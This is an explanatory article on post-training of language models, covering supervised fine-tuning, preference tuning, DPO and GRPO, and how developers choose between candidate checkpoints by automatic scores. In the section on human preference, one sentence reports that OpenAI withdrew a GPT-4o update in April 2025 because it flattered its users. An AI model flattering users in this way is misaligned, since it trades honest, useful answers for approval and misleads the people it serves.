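# Instruction tuning of language models and the use of automatic scores to choose between candidate models

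## What instruction tuning is and which decisions are made by score

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a language model carry out requests. A base model, which has completed just its first and longest stage of training, only predicts what comes next in a text. Developers turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT through more rounds of training, together called post-training. Some writers use "instruction tuning" only for the first of these rounds, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example requests with good answers. Others use it for all of post-training.

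To produce one model, developers train many, varying the data and settings and saving copies during training. They mostly choose between these candidates by automatic scores, which a program computes without a person reading the answers, because human judgement is slow and expensive. The choice is good only if the best-scoring model is also the one people would have preferred, which is not always the case.

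### One prompt, two models

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a computation that uses them. GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The computation turns the weights and the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

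*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the result. A prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, including one for a story about a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made from GPT-3 by instruction tuning, started writing the frog story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this difference, but they did not select the outputs. On another of their examples, a question about a piece of code, GPT-3 gave an answer about half the time.

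GPT-3 was working as trained when it continued a writing assignment with more assignments, because such assignments often appear in lists on the web. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." GPT-3 could probably already write the story. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the extra training as unlocking capabilities that were difficult to bring out through prompts alone, and reports that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

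In a training run, a program feeds the model small batches of examples and adjusts the weights a little after each batch, often for thousands of steps. From time to time it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete model that the developer can test, train further or release, and two checkpoints from the same run can behave differently. The candidates are the models the developer chooses between, which may come from the same run or from different training recipes.

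Developers usually compare candidates on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a fixed rule for marking the answers. Often they would rather know human preference, meaning which of two answers people choose when they see both. People do not always agree on this. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The preferred answer is also not always the correct one.

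### How the training came to have several stages

Instruction tuning began with existing test sets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and question answering, and wrote ten templates for each that phrased the task as an instruction. They trained a base model of 137 billion parameters on the result and called it FLAN. To check whether the training helped with new kinds of task, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type and, for each cluster, tested a model trained only on other clusters. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples in the prompt. Models trained on the same data without the instructions did substantially worse on new tasks. Instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen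 tasks.

Other groups, including those behind T0 and Natural Instructions, built larger collections in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues counted 96 million examples in the largest version of T0, compared with 1.2 million in FLAN. Researchers still use the second edition of Natural Instructions, also known as Super-NaturalInstructions, as a test set.

InstructGPT instead started from prompts that customers had typed. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these answers. The labellers then ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer by how much the labellers would like it. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights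 to make high-reward answers more likely. Labellers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3.

The same labellers preferred InstructGPT to a copy of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN collection 78% of the time, and to one trained on the T0 collection 79% of the time. One reason, according to Ouyang and colleagues, is that public datasets consist of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

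Human-written answers were expensive, and from late 2022 language models began to write the answers instead. Existing models wrote the training examples in the Self-Instruct method and for Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford model. Lambert describes the general recipe in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training. Developers start with good prompts, ask a strong model for variations on them, and have the same or another model write the answers, which easily yields ten times the data. The answers contain mistakes, and a corrected edition of the Alpaca data soon circulated. But the datasets grew fast. According to Lambert, training on about 10,000 good human-written examples could match the state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared. The SFT data for Tülu 3, an open model family from 2024, had roughly 300 million tokens, and the reasoning data for Olmo 3 a year later had about 20 billion.

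Both families come from the Allen Institute for AI and use the training sequence now common among open models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran SFT, then preference tuning on pairs of answers with one marked as better, then reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the answer is right. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept these stages and split the family into a branch that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the direct branch was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples, then 2.2 million examples without reasoning, then some 260,000 preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applies part of the pipeline to a different architecture and stops after preference tuning. Lambert and colleagues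 complain that most successful developers disclose little about their data or recipes, so the open projects supply much of the detailed evidence.

### What developers decide by score

At each stage the developer faces much the same choices:

- which examples to keep, for instance whether to drop answers that fail a correctness check;
- which data mixture to use, that is, which datasets and how much of each;
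- which learning rate to set (how far each step moves the weights);
- how long to train;
- which checkpoint to pass on to the next stage;
- at the end, which candidate to release.

The choice of data mixture is the least obvious of these decisions to an outsider. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces part of the breakdown for Olmo 3's direct branch. Of about 2.1 million SFT examples, 302,406 are chats from WildChat, 227,579 teach the use of tools, 186,345 are Python problems, and 69 are fixed replies that the developers wrote by hand. No theory determines that tool use should make up a ninth of the total. Lambert describes developers working by trial, adding a dataset to the current mix and looking at the scores, or removing one and checking whether the scores drop.

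Training settings differ just as widely. In the Olmo 3 training runs of *WildTrace* (2026), the learning rate for SFT was eighty times the rate for preference tuning. Ouyang and colleagues tried seven learning rates for their two smaller models and five for the largest, varied the length of training, and used the reward model's score to choose among the results. Wei and colleagues instead reported FLAN's results from the last checkpoint, at 30,000 steps.

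Ettinger and colleagues write that they run every stage of post-training several times because its theory is less developed than that of base-model training. For SFT of their 32-billion-parameter model, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. They then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, checkpoint merging and confirmation before starting the next stage.

The developer also has to decide which score counts, because scores disagree. When Lambert and colleagues took their largest Tülu 3 model from SFT to preference tuning, its average over the test suite rose from 77.5 to 79.6 while its result on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9. Someone building a mathematics tutor might have kept the earlier checkpoint. (The final stage brought MATH up to 67.3.)

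### Why people cannot judge every choice

A modest search at one stage might try six data mixtures, each at four learning rates, and save five checkpoints from each run. That makes 24 training runs and 120 candidates.

Suppose people rank the candidate models by reading pairs of answers. With *n* judgements per comparison of two models, the measured win rate has a standard error of at most 0.5/√*n*. A 95% margin of error of ±5 percentage points then needs (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 384 judgements, or roughly 400. The number of comparisons depends on how the ranking is designed. The hours below assume two minutes per judgement, which is a guess and is low for long answers.

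| Design | Comparisons of models | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate against every other | 7,140 | 2,856,000 | 95,200 |
| Sorting, with no wasted comparisons | at least 661 | 264,400 | 8,813 |
| Every candidate against one fixed opponent | 120 | 48,000 | 1,600 |

Even the smallest design would occupy a team the size of InstructGPT's, 40 people, for a full working week, and its results would be rough. The margin of error on the difference between two candidates would be about seven points (somewhat less if all candidates answer the same prompts), and neighbouring checkpoints may well differ by less than that. Cutting the five-point margin to one point would take 25 times as many judgements, or 1.2 million.

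With three stages of 120 candidates each, a developer who passes on only the winner of each stage has 360 candidates to judge. One who carried every candidate forward would end with 120³, or about 1.7 million. Passing on only the winner keeps the search manageable, but later stages then build on any mistake made in an earlier one.

In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) had three people each rate the answers of 12 model configurations to 300 prompts. This required 10,800 readings, with three ratings per reading, for a tenth as many candidates as in the example. Their annotation budget limited them to 20 of the 119 available English tasks. When they used GPT-4 to rate the answers instead, it took 15 to 20 minutes and cost around $100. They considered this far quicker than human evaluation but not much cheaper.

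In a training pipeline, the delay from human judging may matter more than the judges' wages. Leaving 1,024 processors idle for a week of judging would cost about $344,000 at $2 per processor-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues use in their own estimate. A developer would find other work for the processors, but the next stage would still have to wait.

### What the choice relies on

Each candidate *c* has an automatic score *s*(*c*) and a preference rate *q*(*c*), the share of comparisons in which people prefer it to some fixed opponent. The developer wants the candidate with the highest *q* but takes the one with the highest *s*. The shortfall is the difference in *q* between the two. If the same candidate has the highest *q* and the highest *s*, the shortfall is zero, however badly the score orders the rest. High average agreement between score and preference is therefore not enough.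 A score can reliably separate strong models from weak ones and still be close to chance when comparing the two best checkpoints of a run, which is the comparison the developer needs it for.

InstructGPT shows that a single benchmark can be a poor proxy for human preference. On DROP, a test of reasoning about the content of a paragraph, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and InstructGPT 15.2, both without worked examples. A developer who chose by DROP score would have kept GPT-3, even though labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, InstructGPT was slightly ahead, 80.7% to 78.1%. Ouyang and colleagues treated the lower DROP score as a real loss rather than a measurement error and worked to reduce it, but what DROP measured had little to do with which answers people liked.

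Human preference is also a stand-in, for how well an answer serves the user. InstructGPT's labellers had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts meant. Their instructions put helpfulness first when they were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. People can also like answers that do them no good, as OpenAI found in April 2025, when it withdrew an update of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

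## Supervised fine-tuning: data, loss and settings

Before supervised fine-tuning, the developer has to put the example conversations into one text format, decide which tokens count toward the loss, assemble and clean the examples, and choose the training settings. *Rufus-Air* (2026), by Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, describes each of these steps for GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters that the team turned into an assistant.

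### The chat template

A base model reads a single sequence of tokens, with nothing to show who is speaking. Developers therefore store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, and use a chat template to turn the list into text. The template puts a marker with the role's name before each message and a closing marker after it. A system message holds background instructions, such as a persona. User messages hold what the person typed, and assistant messages hold the model's answers. To get an answer, a program converts the conversation so far to text, adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and lets the model predict tokens until it produces the closing marker. An answer is the likely continuation of text in this format.

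Model families use different markers. Lambert warns that even a small mismatch between the template and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can break training. Public datasets also come in many formats, so Chang and colleagues converted all of theirs to one, repaired malformed tags and unfinished turns, and dropped records with no assistant answer to learn from. The template also matters in testing, because a candidate given the wrong markers can score badly for reasons unrelated to its weights.

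### The loss

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … it is

L = −Σ mₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to token xₜ, given the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens in assistant messages and 0 for all others.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the example answer has three tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

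| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| full stop | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| closing marker | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Sum | | 1.022 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.36, which is the model's chance of writing exactly this answer, and −ln 0.36 is 1.022. If a training step raised the probability of "Paris" to 0.60, the loss would fall to 0.839. A model more likely to write "The capital is Paris" has a higher loss, although that answer is equally correct, because the loss only measures how likely the example's exact wording is. The loss also includes the closing marker, so the model learns when to stop.

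With the mask, the model still receives the question as input, and every prediction depends on it, but training does not push the model towards writing questions. Without the mask, it would learn to write both sides of the conversation. GPT-3 tended to respond to a writing assignment with more assignments, which shows why a developer would not want this.

In a conversation with several turns, the developer can train on every assistant message or only on the last. Tool use adds search results or program output to the text. Chang and colleagues masked these from the loss, along with the system and user messages. They also removed the assistant's reasoning from before the user's latest request. Of their 44.5 billion tokens, 27.0 billion (60.8%) counted towards the loss.

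### Shares by example and by token

Because the loss is a sum over tokens, a long answer has more influence on the weights than a short one. The breakdown of the Rufus-Air data shows how much this matters. The last column is the average number of trained tokens per example.

| Category | Share of examples | Share of trained tokens | Trained tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent (using tools) | 39.6% | 14.2% | 1,100 |
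| General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% | 2,100 |
| Science and engineering | 15.1% | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| Mathematics | 12.7% | 29.4% | 6,900 |
| Code | 8.8% | 15.7% | 5,400 |
| Coding agent | 6.1% | 19.7% | 9,700 |

Most of the examples in this dataset are about using tools, but mathematics has the largest share of the trained tokens. Mathematics and coding-agent data together make up 18.8% of the examples and 49.1% of the trained tokens, because mathematical answers contain long reasoning and a coding agent may take many steps to finish one task. Tool use made up a ninth of the mixture for Olmo 3's direct branch, but that earlier figure is a share of examples, so it doesn't show how much of the training went into tool use.

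A training program can also average the loss within each example before combining the examples. If one answer has 10 tokens and another has 990, the short answer gets 1% of the weight when the program averages over all 1,000 tokens, but 50% when it averages each answer first. A program that averages on each processor separately and then averages the results can produce a weighting in between by accident. Two developers with the same data and learning rate may therefore be weighting their examples quite differently.

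### Where the examples come from

People wrote many of the early instruction-tuning examples. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 examples. The researchers wrote 200 themselves and took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from Super-NaturalInstructions. The Stack Exchange answers had to have a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. The researchers excluded answers that were in the first person or referred to other answers, because these don't sound like an assistant's answers. They chose the Reddit stories by hand, because jokes often get more votes there than helpful replies.

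Models write most of the answers in the much larger current datasets. Chang and colleagues took all their examples from 17 public datasets and neither commissioned new human writing nor generated answers themselves. Other companies' models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, had already written many of the answers in those datasets, so the Rufus-Air recipe depends on stronger models even though Amazon did not run any for this stage.

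Ettinger and colleagues used existing prompts for the reasoning branch of Olmo 3 but had models write new answers to many of them. For Python problems they sampled up to 16 answers per prompt from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and kept those that passed test cases written by GPT-4.1. For prompts with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, they kept only answers that a program accepted. They also removed unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition and data with unclear licences.

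Training on another model's answers copies that model's peculiarities. Ettinger and colleagues removed answers that mentioned other developers, since these might have taught Olmo to introduce itself as someone else's product. They also added 290 prompts about Olmo's identity and cut back on simple greetings, which were too common, and on requests the model could not fulfil, such as requests for images. They judged that this improved the model's behaviour, but they tested it with their own informal questions, not a public benchmark.

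Deduplication can be as simple as comparing hashes, short codes that are the same for identical texts. For the coding problems of a later training stage, Chang and colleagues put each problem into lower case and standardised the spaces before computing its hash. This removes exact copies but misses rewordings. Some repetition is deliberate, as in Olmo 3's mathematics data, which contain the same prompt up to 16 times with different answers. A filter that kept each prompt only once would have removed most of these data.

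### Screening against the benchmarks

Some training examples turn out to be benchmark questions. A model can then score well by recalling the answer, and a data mixture that contains the leaked questions may beat a better mixture that does not. The usual defence is to search the training data for phrases from the benchmark, typically eight words long. Chang and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Join all the messages of a training example and put them into lower case.
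2. Take about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark question.
3. Count how many of them occur word for word in the training example.
4. Drop the example if at least half the phrases from any one question occur in it.

The question fragment "A train leaves the station at noon and travels at sixty kilometres per hour" has 14 words, which form seven overlapping eight-word phrases. If a training example has "eighty" in place of "sixty", only three of the seven phrases (43%) still match, so the example stays in. A 40-word question has 33 such phrases, and changing one word breaks at most eight of them. At least 76% still match, so the example is dropped. The test therefore catches long questions with altered numbers but can miss short ones, and it misses thoroughly reworded questions of any length.

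The researchers ran the procedure against ten benchmarks and removed 3,529 examples. Of these, 3,321 overlapped with Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and all 3,321 came from a single synthetic dataset. The procedure also wrongly flagged 11,874 examples because they shared standard testing code with one task in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The researchers checked these matches by hand and kept the examples.

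For mathematics and science benchmarks, Chang and colleagues checked every eight-word phrase rather than a sample, and also used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The phrase search found 26 contaminated pairs of question and example. Reading through the closest embedding matches turned up another 42, so the phrase search alone had missed most of the confirmed cases. They used only the phrase search for the other ten benchmarks, so reworded questions from those could well have stayed in the data. In total, the screening removed 4,187 examples, less than 0.05% of the dataset.

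Ettinger and colleagues also used eight-token phrases and a threshold of one half for Olmo 3. To reduce false positives, they ignored stock phrases, which they identified separately for each benchmark. In mathematics, they ignored matches made up mostly of single characters, since unrelated equations often share strings of symbols.

### Training settings

An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The peak learning rate is the largest value the learning rate reaches during the run.

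| | LIMA | Olmo 3, 32B reasoning model | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Examples | 1,000 | 2.25 million | 9.01 million |
| Tokens | about 750,000 | 45.2 billion | 27.0 billion |
| Epochs | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Peak learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, merged | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch | 32 examples | 4 million tokens | 4,096 examples |

The token counts are not quite comparable because LIMA's includes the prompts, Rufus-Air's covers only the trained tokens of one epoch, and Olmo 3's appears to cover both epochs. More epochs also don't necessarily mean more steps. LIMA's 15 epochs come to fewer than 500 steps, compared with 7,112 for Rufus-Air. Neither group used its final checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues picked one by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, and Chang and colleagues continued from step 3,799, about 1.6 epochs in, because benchmark scores had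 stopped improving while the loss kept falling.

The Rufus-Air learning rate rises from near zero to a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 100 steps, then declines gradually towards a tenth of the peak. Chang and colleagues chose the peak after trial runs with smaller batches. Training was unstable at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, while at 1 × 10⁻⁴ and below the loss fell steadily. These trials show which rates are too high, but not whether 5 × 10⁻⁵ gives better answers than, say, 2 × 10⁻⁵.

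Ettinger and colleagues trained models at several learning rates and compared them on their benchmark suite. To help choose between them, they also asked each candidate informal questions and read the answers. The 32-billion-parameter model they took forward was a merge, a weighted average of the parameters from two runs with different learning rates. They limited training to two epochs to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples more closely while getting worse on new ones.

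Lambert gives 1 × 10⁻⁵ as a typical learning rate for this stage, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for training a base model. Both recent recipes use much higher rates than his fine-tuning figure. Their batches are also far larger than LIMA's, and larger batches usually allow bigger steps because the average gradient is less noisy.

### Does this stage teach style or ability?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in base-model training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for supervised fine-tuning. To test this, they made LIMA by fine-tuning a base model of 65 billion parameters on their 1,000 examples, and asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts.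 The workers judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

That is good evidence of what people like in answers to everyday requests but much weaker evidence of ability, as Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx showed in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the other copy 0.24% of the time. A developer choosing by that win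 rate would have picked the model with less than a third of the other's accuracy. On questions that require combining several facts, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate copy.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size of 7,500 mathematics problems.

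Chang and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning a capability-building stage, "not a warm-up". They compared their model, Rufus-Air, after this stage alone with GLM-4.5-Air, the finished assistant from the base model's developer, whose training also included reinforcement learning. Rufus-Air scored higher on IFBench, which tests exact compliance with instructions (57.8 against 33.6), and on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (90.8 against 84.2). It scored lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (68.2 against 73.9). The 6.6-point lead on AIME is not much larger than the 4.6 points by which repeated tests of the same checkpoint differed.

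Both assistants started from the same base model, so the IFBench gap shows that post-training makes a large difference. But the comparison includes neither the base model nor a version trained on a small sample of the data, so it doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning created the ability. Chang and colleagues themselves write that the stage "elicits much of the model's capability", which is close to Zhou and colleagues' claim.

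Part of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis itself, which does not define knowledge or say how well the model has to perform. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced it with something measurable. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

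This is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough, the model must already contain most of what the task requires.

On GSM8K, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. This supports the hypothesis for most of the available performance. It also explains how critics could keep finding gains from more data, since the last few percentage points may need far more information than the first fifty.

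Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared base models with their post-trained versions. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes scored little better. But post-training also raised the best score, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with GSM8K, since the post-training data for both models included its training problems. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it cannot isolate the effect of the supervised stage. The measured program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program.

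Other tests also find that style accounts for part of the change but not all of it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from retraining only its output layer, which turns internal values into token probabilities. By this measure, superficial knowledge explains much of the improvement in safety but not the improvement in reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so the method's failure on mathematics does not prove that the base model lacked the ability. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that, for a model of only 1 billion parameters, a minimal supervised stage was enough to teach the format, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

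*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning makes it hallucinate more. But Raghavendra and colleagues found that a model already trained to reason in several steps could learn and use news from after its pretraining.

On the evidence so far, the hypothesis holds up well for tone and format but is too strong for mathematics and other reasoning. A thousand examples can produce an assistant that people like, so a developer who measures only preference may see little reason to collect more. Further imitation can also harm a model that has already been fine-tuned. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their finished supervised model on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, its performance got worse. The same answers helped when they paired each with a worse one and trained the model to prefer the better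 one.

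## Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model only learns to imitate the answers it is given. The later stages also use worse answers, so a person, a trained model or a program has to distinguish good answers from bad ones. In preference tuning, the model trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers during training, and each answer gets a reward, a number that determines whether similar answers become more or less likely.

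### Reward models

Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than people can read, so a reward model trained on labellers' choices scores them instead. Developers usually build this reward model from a language model by adding an output layer that gives a single number at the end of an answer.

The labellers compare answers rather than grade them, so training needs a formula that links scores to comparisons. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952:

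P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 82%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The training loss is −ln P for the choice the labeller made. In the example it is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B, so training changes the scores much more when the choice is surprising. If labellers disagree and three in four prefer A, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. The formula puts all answers on one scale, so it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert calls it a useful approximation.

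Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, and adding the same constant to both answers' scores does not change the reward model's loss. The loss therefore does not fix a common zero point across prompts. When Chang and colleagues ran an open reward model on two public datasets, the preferred answers averaged 17.1 in one and −4.2 in the other, but this does not show that the second set of answers was worse. A developer can compare two candidate models by their average reward only if both answer the same prompts.

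The simplest way to train with a reward model is rejection sampling. The model generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer runs supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Lambert warns against selecting the highest-scoring answers across all prompts instead, because this can favour easy prompts. In his example with five prompts, the top five answers include two for one prompt and none for another.

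### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning with a reward model usually tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, π is the model in training, and y is an answer it generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, typically the supervised checkpoint. The KL term is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the model's answers, and measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates.

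In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could train on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

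L = −ln σ( β ln[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β ln[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

The chosen answer is y_c and the rejected one is y_r. In effect, each answer's score is now β times the change in its log-probability since the start of the stage. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| | Reference model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −40 | −35 | +5 |
| Rejected answer | −42 | −52 | −10 |

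With β = 0.1, the difference between the scores is 0.1 × (5 + 10) = 1.5, and the loss is 0.20, as in the reward-model example. At the start of the stage, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.01, the same changes would lower the loss only to 0.62, so training would tend to push the probabilities much further apart. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

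The reference model also makes the comparison between long and short answers fairer. A long answer nearly always has a lower probability than a short one, because its probability is a product of more factors. Measuring each answer's probability relative to its probability under the reference model removes most of this difference.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the log-probability of the chosen answer had fallen by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 20, the loss would still be 0.20, although the model would be less likely to write either. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not appear in any training pair.

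For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used a version of DPO that normalises for answer length, since a long answer has more tokens over which its log-probability can change. This version did better than the other preference-tuning methods they tried. They chose DPO over PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, because it was simpler and needed less compute to experiment with, but they did not claim that PPO would have given a worse model.

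### Where the preference pairs come from

DPO still needs someone or something to mark the better answer. For Tülu 3, the supervised checkpoint and several other models answered the same prompts, and a model judge (a language model asked to grade answers) compared the results. This produced 354,192 training examples. Preference tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average over twelve tests from 72.6 to 76.2.

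More than half of that rise came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares the candidate's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Its score rose from 26.3 to 49.6, while the other eleven tests rose by an average of 1.8 points and the safety score fell from 94.4 to 89.0. Model judges labelled the training pairs and also scored AlpacaEval 2, so the jump is weaker evidence of what people prefer than its size suggests.

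For the reasoning branch of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 32B write the chosen answer to each of 200,000 prompts and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, write the rejected one. They assumed that the stronger model's answer was better instead of using a judge to compare the two. This follows delta learning, the idea that a pair's usefulness depends mainly on the difference in quality between its answers. That would explain why the Qwen3 32B answers helped in pairs after they had done harm as examples to imitate. Using a judge was also less practical because judge-labelled pairs work best with answers from many different models, and few open models at the time showed their reasoning.

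The researchers filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, since a mistake in a rejected answer can make the contrast more useful. The weakness of this method is that the preference label reflects every difference between the two models, including length and style. For the branch that answers directly, they combined these pairs with pairs labelled by a judge and found that both kinds helped.

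The scores of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model show what each stage contributed. All are averages of three runs.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
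| IFBench (harder checkable instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |

Preference tuning produced most of the programming gain but slightly lowered the scores for following instructions. Reinforcement learning that specifically rewarded following instructions then raised those scores by 12 to 13 points.

### Reinforcement learning on groups of answers

Most of the recent open recipes use some form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. One step works as follows:

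1. The current model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 16, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A reward model, a model judge or a program scores each answer.
3. The training program computes each answer's advantage, which says how much better it scored than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in the others less likely.

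The updated model then answers the next batch of prompts. In the original version, the advantage of answer *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average for this purpose.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1.5, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.5 = −0.5. Some recent recipes leave out the division by the standard deviation, and some compare each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

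| Version | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by the standard deviation | 1.5 | −0.5 |
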